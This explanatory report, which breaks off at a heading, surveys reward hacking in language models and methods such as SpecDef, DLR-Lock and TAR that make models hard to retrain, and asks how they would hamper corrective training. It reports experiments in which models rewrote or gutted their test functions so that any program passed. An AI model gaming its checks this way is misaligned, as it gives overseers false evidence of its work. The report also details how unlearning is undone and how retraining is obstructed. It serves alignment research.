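# Making a model hard to retrain toward reward hacking, and what that does to later corrective training

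## Reward hacking, corrective training and obstruction

Reward hacking happens when an AI system gets a high score from its training signal without doing what its designers wanted. In language models, it is easy to see in programming tasks, where automatic tests supply the score and a model can sometimes interfere with the tests. Developers can train a model to stop reward hacking, but later training may bring the behavior back. One conceivable remedy, borrowed from work on keeping dangerous knowledge out of published models, is to alter the corrected model so that further training can't easily restore the old behavior. The same alteration can also obstruct training that people want, including a second round of correction if the first missed something.

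### A model that rewrites its tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming puzzles. A program earned half a point if it compiled and three more if it passed every test. The models could also edit the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. Both tried to rewrite the tests almost from the first step, but mostly failed because their own programs could not pass the new checks they wrote. For a while they went back to honest attempts, but the puzzles were hard and these earned little. From about the 25th step, the models began editing the test function again, this time replacing its checks with print statements that let any program through. Phi-4-mini ended up rewriting the tests in 99.9% of its attempts on fresh puzzles. With the tests locked again, it solved 1.2% of the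 puzzles, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access to the tests.

Wu and Tang deliberately let the model edit the test function, and they point out that withdrawing edit access is generally simpler than repairing the model. Real training environments have loopholes that are harder to foresee. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that searched the company's coding environments for weaknesses. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their clean-up procedures did not cover.

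A stricter definition of reward hacking needs two scores. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an arithmetic puzzle in which the model receives one file for its answer and another that contains the test. The proxy reward, $R_{\text{proxy}}$, is 1 when the test file reports success. The true reward, $R_{\text{true}}$, is 1 when the arithmetic is right. An attempt counts as a hack when

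$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0.$$

Training uses only the proxy reward. In realistic tasks the true reward is often impractical to compute, so a good deal of cheating can go unnoticed while the proxy score rises.

### Correction and relearning

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen body of data. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired outputs. The gradient gives how quickly, and in which direction, the loss changes as each weight changes, and each training step uses it to adjust the weights to lower the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one step. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces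 its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking typically arises in reinforcement learning, though a model can also learn it from examples.

Corrective training is further training meant to remove or reduce a fault the model has already learned. The MiMo developers, for instance, turned hacking cases from their early experiments into training examples and added them to a middle stage of the model's training. The content of such examples matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored 63.5 on a hacking scale from 0 to 100 after fine-tuning on a mixture that included 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the hacking examples from the mixture did not change the score. Replacing them with good-faith answers lowered the score by 21 points, but it was still about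 twice the original model's.

Relearning is the return of a trained-out behavior under further training, usually measured in training steps. A low hacking rate before that training starts is weak evidence of how long the return will take. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which roughly 1.2% contained cheating. The models then cheated at a rate near zero. Once reinforcement learning began, most of the larger ones learned to exploit the test within 100 steps, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at hacking rates between 80% and 90%. Without the contaminated examples, neither learned to hack under the same reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero in both cases, for reasons that remain unclear. Nobody had trained the habit out of these models, so this is not relearning in the strict sense, but it does show that a disposition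 can remain almost unseen in a model until training rewards it.

### Removing a behavior and obstructing its return

Removal takes out whatever in the model produces the unwanted behavior. Obstruction leaves that in place and makes further training slower, costlier or unstable.

Methods that developers might think remove a behavior often only suppress it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, ranks most gradient-based methods at the lowest level of its scale, where the model stops producing the output under ordinary prompts but the knowledge behind it may persist in the weights. GRAFT, the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), attempts removal more directly by confining reward hacking to a chosen set of weights during training and then disabling those weights.

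General obstruction makes a model harder to train on any data. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, replace parts of a network with substitutes that give nearly the same outputs but need far more memory to train. They accept that users with harmless purposes will need the extra memory too. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, raise the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the weights change, which forces anyone retraining the model to take very small steps. Selective obstruction is meant to affect only training toward a chosen unwanted behavior. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes adding a layer that blocks the gradient for prohibited inputs but lets the model train normally on ordinary ones. All three methods are meant to leave everyday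 use unchanged, so a user may discover the obstruction only when trying to train the model.

The speed at which a model relearns a behavior is a rough test of whether the behavior was removed. In an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights until it stopped reciting a secret it had memorized. When retrained directly on the secret, the edited model recovered it in one step, while the unedited model took two. Such fast relearning is good evidence that the behavior was never removed. Slow relearning is more ambiguous, because the step count alone doesn't show whether the behavior is gone or is intact but obstructed.

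Developers use obstruction because of results like these. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the tamper-resistance method TAR in response to safeguards that broke down after a few fine-tuning steps. Rosati and colleagues later compared TAR with other methods for making a Llama model with 8 billion weights forget hazardous biology. With nine of the methods compared, the model initially scored between 20% and 34% on a test of that knowledge. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a common choice for fine-tuning, retraining raised all nine scores above 60% within an average of 23 to 70 steps.

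Retraining can restore forgotten knowledge even when the data isn't about the forgotten subject. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues took image classifiers that had unlearned particular examples and fine-tuned them on only the data they were still supposed to know. Accuracy on the unlearned examples recovered from around 50% to nearly 100%. For language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the sentence structure of harmless data mattered more than its topic. With one unlearning method, text with a similar structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few updates, while text on the forgotten topic restored none of them.

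The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, cannot step in when this happens. Reward hacking raises a further concern because a model can relearn it without anyone intending it to. A company that trains a coding model against tests with loopholes rewards hacks even if it doesn't realize it.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier framework from Rosati's group, gives four conditions that an obstruction method should meet. In this framework, an attacker has a harmful dataset, $D_{\text{harmful}}$, and too few training steps to build a comparable model from scratch. $M$ is the ordinary model and $M^*$ the immunized one. The function $f$ measures how harmful the model is after $t$ steps of the attacker's training, and $\phi$ is the highest level of harm the defender will accept.

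The first condition is resistance. Strong resistance requires that the model never cross the threshold, however long the attacker trains:

$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Under weak resistance, the model can eventually cross the threshold. The defender tries to maximize the number of training steps this takes, so that the attack requires more resources than the attacker has. Obstruction, as this report defines it, aims for weak resistance.

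The second condition, stability, is that the immunized model $M^*$ should perform about as well as the original model $M$ on harmless tasks before any retraining. Under the framework, immunization also should not make the model easier to trick into misbehaving with clever prompts.

The third condition is generalization, which is necessary because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A method developed on one set of harmful examples has to work against others from the same domain, and ideally against examples from a different domain. For reward hacking, generalizing within a domain might mean that a model protected against one way of rewriting tests also resists relearning other ways. Generalizing across domains, which is harder, might mean that the model also resists learning to flatter a human grader.

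Trainability is the fourth. Let $E(M, t)$ be the lowest error that the ordinary model reaches on a harmless task after $t$ steps of training for it, and $E(M^*, t)$ the same for the immunized model. The condition is then

$$E(M^*, t_1) \approx E(M, t_2) \quad \text{with } |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon.$$

When people train both models on harmless data, the immunized one should reach about the same performance as the ordinary one in about the same number of steps, with $\epsilon$ as the tolerated difference. (The framework's formula takes the minimum of a quantity that elsewhere means capability, where higher is better. The minimum makes sense only if the quantity is an error, as it is here.) The framework recommends checking this condition on tasks that the model does badly at without extra training, so that there is visible room to improve.

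Counting training steps doesn't measure how much computing time each step takes. Sakamoto and colleagues measure retraining in hours of computing time, and they designed their method to make each step take longer. A model could in principle meet the trainability condition as written while its users need several times as much computing time to train it.

Trainability is optional in the framework because a defense without it would still protect against harmful fine-tuning. According to the framework, however, such a defense would face strong social pressure. Businesses and researchers get a great deal of value from retraining models, and people with no bad intentions would have a reason to break the protection to do their ordinary work.

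That optional status makes sense for a developer who publishes a model and is finished with it. It fits reward hacking less well, because the developer who makes a model hard to retrain may soon need to retrain it. The framework also assumes that the model is already safe when it is immunized. If only some of the model's reward hacking has been trained out, obstruction could protect the remaining faults along with the correction.

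### The later training at stake

Three kinds of later training could suffer.

The most obvious reason to retrain a model again is correction, since a first attempt can be incomplete. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), retraining did not eliminate a model's tampering with its own reward. Ordinary models may be easier to correct the second time. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model once trained on alignment data recovers good behavior substantially faster when trained on such data again, even after other training has weakened that behavior. A model made hard to retrain might lose this advantage.

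Benign customization is fine-tuning by a user or company for its own harmless purpose, such as teaching a model the format of a hospital's discharge letters. Developers sell this kind of fine-tuning as a service and also allow it on models whose weights they publish. *Token Buncher* (2025) lists commercial offerings from OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon that include reinforcement learning.

Capability updates are further training by the developer to add knowledge or skill. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that they are routine. For a coding model, they may involve a long run of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a setting where reward hacking tends to arise.

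A single trainability score could hide large differences among these uses. Corrective data often contains the tasks on which the model cheats, so a selective obstruction may be much more likely to interfere with corrective training than with training on the discharge letters.

### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have tested obstruction mostly on hazardous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon, and on compliance with harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026), for example, tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and scores them on safety and general usefulness. The immunization framework covers only supervised fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* covers reinforcement learning, but its attacker wants unsafe answers. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an obstruction method against the relearning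 of reward hacking.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a written set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. This method was not designed to make retraining difficult. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The models taught the rules also learned to hack, although they still hacked less than the original on short written tasks unlike those in training.

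OpenAI researchers had a more encouraging result with a related approach. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as honesty and caution, which lowered its reward hacking. The model also resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model did. But that fine-tuning taught inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, so the result provides little evidence about how quickly reward hacking would return.

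*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a closer parallel to general obstruction by penalizing a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its earlier behavior. Without the penalty, hacking on coding tasks reached 49.8%. A stronger penalty suppressed hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so it also prevented most of the useful learning. The trainer can lower this penalty at will, unlike an obstruction built into the weights.

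Some of the findings on hazardous knowledge probably carry over to reward hacking, while others probably don't. General obstruction acts on the training process whatever the data, so a method that slows the relearning of biology should also slow the relearning of hacks to some degree. Selective obstruction needs a description or examples of what to block, which are harder to supply for hacks because a model can invent ones it has never seen, whereas facts about a pathogen are fairly fixed. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a model that had seen cheating examples learned to overwrite the test file, while another that had seen none changed the target number in the puzzle until it matched a sum it could do.

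## Obstruction that slows every kind of training

General obstruction changes how a model responds to weight updates, which every kind of training relies on. The two leading examples are SpecDef, from Rosati's group, which raises curvature, and DLR-Lock, from Apple, which replaces parts of the model with ones that take more resources to train. Neither method uses examples of unwanted behavior, so neither can slow an attack without also slowing a developer's correction.

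### Why the steepest direction limits all the others

In the simplest form of training, gradient descent, each step moves the weights a short distance downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k).$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which is the same for every weight.

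Near a low point, the loss resembles a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The error shrinks as long as $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots so far that the error grows. The learning rate therefore has to stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold for neural networks under plain gradient descent, and tracks a closely related measure of curvature in language models with up to 7 billion weights.

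Suppose that a developer wants to correct some reward hacking, and that the correction lies along a direction with curvature 1. The developer uses a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, which is safely below the limit. After $k$ steps, the fraction of the error that remains is $(1 - 1/\lambda_{\max})^k$, so cutting the error to 1% takes

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1 - 1/\lambda_{\max})}$$

steps. When the largest curvature is 10, that is about 44 steps. When it is 10,000, it is about 46,000. The curvature along the correction's own direction is 1 in both cases, and all the extra steps come from a steep direction somewhere else. Relearning the hack along another direction with curvature 1 would slow down by exactly the same amount. A learning rate just under $2/\lambda_{\max}$ would roughly halve the larger figure, which doesn't help much.

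Because the correction doesn't involve the steep direction, the developer could use a bigger learning rate if the loss were a perfect bowl and the error in the steep direction were exactly zero. But with a largest curvature of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies any error in that direction by −999, so an error of one billionth grows to about 1 in size in three steps. Real training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes it hard to keep the error at exactly zero.

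The training data still matters to some extent because, as Kalra and colleagues show, the size of a single safe step depends on how much of the gradient points in steep directions. If 1% of the squared gradient lies along a direction with curvature 10,000 and the rest along directions with curvature 1, the effective curvature for that step is about 101. Training can take larger steps for a while on data whose gradients barely point in the steep directions.

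### Two bounds on the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues base SpecDef on two standard results about how long training takes. For plain gradient descent, the number of steps $k$ is

$$k \ge \frac{\left(L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For Nesterov's method, which speeds up gradient descent by adding momentum, it is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

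In both formulas, $\theta_0$ is the starting set of weights, $\theta_*$ is the set that training is heading for, and $\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert$ is the distance between them. $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change, and it is at least as large as the largest curvature. Training succeeds in the first formula when the size of the gradient is at most the tolerance $\epsilon$, and in the second when the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. The second formula also assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) throughout the region in question.

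Making $L$ a thousand times larger multiplies the first bound by a million and the second by about 32. No method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate in the worst case, so a better method of this type can reduce the effect of curvature but can't remove it.

However, these guarantees only give a number of steps that is certain to be enough, and a particular run may finish much sooner. Raising $L$ weakens the guarantee but does not prove that every run will be slow, so the theory needs experiments to back it up.

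According to the formulas, increasing the distance $\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert$ would also slow training. Rosati and colleagues reject this option because a pretrained model is already close to the weights that most fine-tuning needs, and earlier attempts to move it further away were ineffective. The remaining option is to change $L$.

### Optimizers that adapt their step sizes

Developers usually train language models with Adam, or its variant AdamW, instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running estimate of how large each weight's gradients have been and divides that weight's updates by the estimate. A weight with large gradients then takes smaller steps without slowing the others, which solves part of the problem.

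Kalra and colleagues find that Adam has a stability limit too, but that the limit applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling. Training is at the edge of stability when this rescaled curvature reaches

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and $\beta_1$ controls how much momentum Adam uses. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the second factor is 19.

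Adam rescales each weight separately, so it can't flatten a direction that is steep only when many weights move together. SpecDef produces mostly this kind of steepness. Rosati and colleagues demonstrated this on a network they trained to tell apart points on two intertwined spirals. The network was small enough for them to compute its full table of curvatures, and after SpecDef the largest entries were for pairs of different weights, not single weights. Adam's best learning rate fell from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, and the network's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, where guessing would give about 50%.

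A small increase in curvature can instead speed Adam up. The gradients get larger, and training progresses faster if the steps are still small enough to be stable. In one test, multiplying the relevant values in 20 layers by only 10 let an ordinary Llama-3-8B model reach the target score in 20 steps instead of 100. A developer who applied SpecDef too weakly might therefore help reward hacking return.

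### SpecDef: a steeper loss with the same outputs

A model's loss can become steeper while its outputs stay the same. For example, a model with two weights that multiplies its input by $ab$ gives identical outputs when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$. But in the second version, adding 0.001 to $b$ doubles the output. With a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the largest curvature at the minimum is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first version and about a million for the second. These two weights could still learn quickly at a tiny learning rate, because small changes to $b$ have such large effects. In a larger network, the other weights would learn slowly because they have to use the same tiny learning rate.

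SpecDef does something similar to the weight matrices of a language model. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of matrices in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$, and after each matrix it inserts an extra layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel out except for rounding error, so the model's answers and benchmark scores hardly change.

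Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least a multiple of the enlarged singular value, where the multiple depends on how well the neighboring parts of the network line up with the enlarged direction. In a small three-layer network, increasing one matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature of the network's output from about 1.5 to about 580 on average. Poor alignment can weaken the effect, which is a reason to modify several layers and many singular values.

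SpecDef is meant to leave a trainer with no usable learning rate. Many language models hardly learn at rates below about $10^{-6}$ because the updates are too small to have an effect, so SpecDef only has to make every higher rate unstable. This reasoning suggests starting with $\alpha$ at about a million, although much smaller values were often enough in the experiments.

The main experiment used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. The researchers enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They then retrained the model on biology questions with AdamW for up to 510 steps, stopping early if it scored above 60% or diverged. They counted the model as diverged if its perplexity doubled on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a model that has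 diverged has lost much of its general language ability.

| Learning rate | Without SpecDef: average steps to pass 60% | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 120 | at least one of three runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 33 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| $10^{-5}$ | 26 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 33 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |

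With $\alpha$ at 10,000, the runs diverged after 10 to 13 steps on average, and the biology score was still around 20%, where it had started.

The theory predicts slow learning, but in the experiment, training mostly breaks the model. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a successful defense, since an attacker wants one that works. A developer trying to correct leftover reward hacking would consider the same result a failed correction.

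The experiment doesn't show whether slower or longer training could overcome the obstruction. Kalra and colleagues describe ordinary networks whose loss jumps when the learning rate is too high but later settles as the network reaches a flatter region. The SpecDef runs stopped as soon as perplexity doubled, so they can't show whether an obstructed model would recover similarly. The researchers also didn't test learning rates below $10^{-6}$, because even the unobstructed model failed to reach the target at those rates within 510 steps. A developer willing to run tens of thousands of steps might still make progress.

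How large $\alpha$ has to be depends on the task. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests, some runs still avoided divergence at most learning rates with an $\alpha$ of 10,000. At one million, every run diverged. They also trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. An $\alpha$ of 1,000 was too weak for that model, but 10,000 made every run diverge. Optimizers designed to cope with uneven curvature didn't get around SpecDef either. The most successful of them, Muon, sometimes trained faster at 1,000 but diverged in every run at 100,000. These results don't establish what value would stop a coding model from relearning to rewrite its tests.

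Before starting a long run, a developer could at least measure how far the usable learning rate had fallen. Kalra and colleagues' method scales a planned weight update up and down until it finds the size at which the loss starts to rise. This usually takes only five or six passes through the model, without computing curvature directly. They developed the method for ordinary models, so its accuracy on one as distorted as SpecDef's is uncertain.

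Rosati and colleagues consider only what they call "global convergence rate control for all distributions", meaning control that applies whatever the training data. They list this as a limitation, and suggest that later work might tie the obstruction to particular data by matching it to particular singular values. In the same discussion, they propose reward hacking as a use for this kind of constraint, in settings where nobody is deliberately attacking the model. They didn't test the idea, and the two points are hard to reconcile. A developer runs reinforcement learning, the usual source of reward hacking, to teach the model something. A version of SpecDef strong enough to stop the hacking would stop the useful learning too. (They also prove that someone who knows the method can undo it, at the price of a larger model.)

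SpecDef blocks all training because of how it is designed, but other defenses against retraining don't necessarily do so. Rosati and colleagues found that models protected by TAR and other earlier methods had singular values close to those of the original model. Users can still fine-tune some of these models on unrelated tasks, which would be difficult if the curvature were high everywhere. However, ordinary retraining at common learning rates overcame the earlier methods. SpecDef held up best in these tests, but it is also the least selective about which training it blocks.

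### DLR-Lock: cheap to run and expensive to train

DLR-Lock splits a network's weights among many thin layers, which adds relatively little to the computing resources needed to run the network but a lot to those needed to train it. A running model can discard each intermediate result as soon as it has produced the next one. Training needs those results again when it works backward through the network to calculate the gradient, so the trainer must either store or recompute them.

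Most language models consist of a stack of layers, each of which contains a feed-forward block that processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sakamoto and colleagues replace every such block with a chain of 140 to 150 thin layers that has about as many weights in total. Each thin layer computes

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + s_i\, U_i\, \sigma\!\left(V_i\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\right).$$

The vector $h_i$ contains $d$ numbers. Norm rescales it, $V_i$ compresses it to $r$ numbers, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function, and $U_i$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers. The scaling factor $s_i$ is learned during training. Because $r$ is much smaller than $d$, each thin layer has few weights, so a long chain of them fits within the original number of weights. This is the "deep low-rank" structure behind the method's name. Training has to store at least $d$ numbers per token for each thin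 layer. When these stored numbers take up most of the memory, the memory needed for straightforward fine-tuning grows at least in proportion to $d/r$.

The researchers first trained each chain separately to copy the outputs of the block it would replace. They then trained all the chains together to make the whole model's predictions match the original's. The match is close but not exact, and some benchmark scores drop by a few points.

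A more direct approach would be to train the ordinary network until it became hard to train. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, rewarding it for high curvature while penalizing any change in its outputs. No run achieved both, even though rescaling, as in the two-weight example, shows that suitable weights exist. The defender has to use gradient descent to find weights where gradient descent works badly. SpecDef avoids this difficulty by calculating the new weights directly, and DLR-Lock by changing the architecture.

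The usual ways of saving memory help less than expected. A user can freeze the chains and train only the rest of the model, but the gradient still has to pass through the chains to reach earlier layers. LoRA has the same problem. Gradient checkpointing does reduce memory, by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, but it raises the computation per token by about a third.

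Sakamoto and colleagues compared the locked and original versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, by fine-tuning both on Wikipedia text at four learning rates, with checkpointing available. At $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the locked model learned more slowly and leveled off at a higher loss. At $10^{-4}$, the highest rate, the locked model diverged while the original trained normally.

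The locked model achieved its lowest loss at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The original reached that same loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens. The locked model also had to recompute intermediate results, which made each token cost 4/3 as much, so the gap in computation was

$$4.8 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 6.4.$$

The researchers treat 6.4 as a minimum that better software can't lower. They measured a 109-fold increase in computing time, but they say this overstates the true difference because the locked model ran without optimized software. However, the locked model never reached the original's lowest loss, so a 6.4-fold increase wouldn't be enough for a user who needed that level of performance.

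Since the training data was Wikipedia text, the experiment directly measures how much the obstruction slows training for a harmless user. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that slowdown, noting that no malicious dataset can avoid it either. Their point has some force for reward hacking, since general obstruction doesn't require a list of hacks in advance. But it also slows the developer's next correction as much as it slows training toward the hacks.

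The 6.4 figure may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into producing attempts. DLR-Lock slows this far less than it slows weight updates, so the slowdown per step is probably smaller. The 4.8-fold gap in tokens reflects how poorly the new architecture learns, and it could be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning.

### Any hacking that remains

SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so the model keeps its faults. If a corrected model still rewrites its tests in 5% of attempts, it will do so at the same rate after SpecDef. DLR-Lock preserves outputs only approximately, and the researchers matched them on ordinary web text, so the hacking rate on coding tasks might shift slightly in either direction.

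Relearning speed is also a poor guide to how much of the hacking remains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can retain less without relearning more slowly, and can relearn more slowly without retaining less. The paper measures what a model retains by its mutual information with the forgotten material, which is how much one reveals about the other. Rescaling the weights in a way that preserves every output leaves the mutual information unchanged but can greatly change the speed of relearning.

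One of their experiments compares two models with 6.9 billion weights. The first model's developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and the second was trained on unfiltered data. Under plain gradient descent on small batches, the filtered model typically needed 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the biology questions it was training on, and the unfiltered model needed 125. The researchers then multiplied one set of matrices in the unfiltered model by 1/24 and another set by 24. These changes canceled out, so the model's knowledge stayed the same, but it now needed 225 updates, more than the filtered model.

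Rescaling can also speed up relearning. In BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, a rescaling that preserved the model's outputs cut the time needed to relearn a removed task from 280 steps to 25. That comparison comes from a single run, but it fits the theory.

At the extreme, a model can retain nothing of a behavior and still relearn it immediately. Suppose the input $X$ is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. With $a = 0$, the output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, so a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, which makes every output correct. The example is artificial because the input already contains the answer, but something similar could happen with reward hacking. A capable coding model that can edit files has most of what it needs to rewrite a test, even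 if it has no leftover tendency to do so.

Fast relearning is therefore weaker evidence of a failed correction than it first appears. A developer who still wants to use relearning speed as evidence should measure it before applying SpecDef or DLR-Lock.

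## Obstruction aimed at one behavior, and benign customization

Unlike SpecDef and DLR-Lock, selective methods use examples of the unwanted behavior. The developer collects harmful text or answers, then alters the model so that training on similar material works poorly. How effective this can be depends on how much the harmful material differs from the benign material used for customization, and most published tests have used very different subjects for the two.

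### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Developers who use TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attack their own model over and over and adjust its weights until the attacks fail. The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The developers first trained it to produce scrambled activations (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text) whenever it read hazardous passages. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell to 27.3%, where guessing would give 25%. But fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to 61.6% on average, so the developers added 750 rounds of further training. Each round has four parts:

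1. Simulated fine-tuning (the inner loop). The developers take a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The attacks vary from round to round. Some train on harmless text first and hazardous text afterwards.
2. Tamper-resistance loss. At several points along those 64 steps, they test the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text. This loss is low when the copy's predictions have high entropy, meaning that it is very uncertain which token comes next.
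3. Retain loss. They return to the weights from before the attack and measure how well the model predicts harmless text. They add a penalty if its activations on that text have moved away from those of the starting model.
4. Outer update. They combine the two gradients and change the real model's weights:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}}\right).$$

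Here $g_{\text{TR}}$ is the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss, $g_{\text{retain}}$ is the gradient of the retain loss, and the two $\lambda$ values set their relative weights. For biology, the developers gave tamper resistance four times the weight of retention. They calculate $g_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked copy's weights but apply it to the weights from before the attack. This is an approximation, because calculating the exact gradient would require accounting for how all 64 steps of the attack depended on the starting weights.

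A more obvious tamper-resistance loss would maximize the attacker's loss. When the developers tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then came back down, so an attacker only had to keep training. Rewarding high entropy instead kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

TAR's objective does not reward trainability. The retain loss measures the model's performance on harmless text before anyone fine-tunes it. If the protected model is still easy to customize, that is a side effect, and checking for it requires a separate test.

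In one such test, the developers fine-tuned two protected models on a harmless subject, economics, for two epochs (passes through the data) and measured their accuracy on high-school economics questions. The model protected against relearning biology improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics, while its hazardous-biology score rose from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model protected against relearning chemistry improved from 58.6% to 62.8%, while its hazardous-chemistry score fell from 28.4% to 27.5%. So the protected models can learn something harmless without recovering much of what TAR suppressed.

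The test didn't include an unprotected model, so the size of the obstruction is unknown. An ordinary Llama trained on the same text might have gained five points or fifteen, and it might have needed far fewer steps. TAR also lowers general test scores, so part of the five-point gain could be the model recovering economics knowledge that TAR had disturbed. The learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in one of the paper's main biology attacks. At the higher rate, the model might reach the same improvement sooner, or it might train badly.

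The trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires that comparison, so the economics result doesn't show whether TAR meets it.

TAR's developers also warn users to keep hazardous text out of their own training data. When TAR resists an attack, the model's general accuracy is low afterwards, so a harmless user whose data contains some hazardous text could end up with a poor model. Keeping data clean can be difficult. The developers later discovered a significant amount of hazardous text in the supposedly harmless data they had used for the retain loss, and they had to clean the dataset and train new models.

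The contamination problem would probably be worse for reward hacking, because the model produces hacks during reinforcement learning, so a company can't remove them from the data in advance. TAR's inner loop would also have to simulate reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, and generating 64 steps' worth of attempts in every round would take much more compute.

### AntiDote: a second network as the attacker

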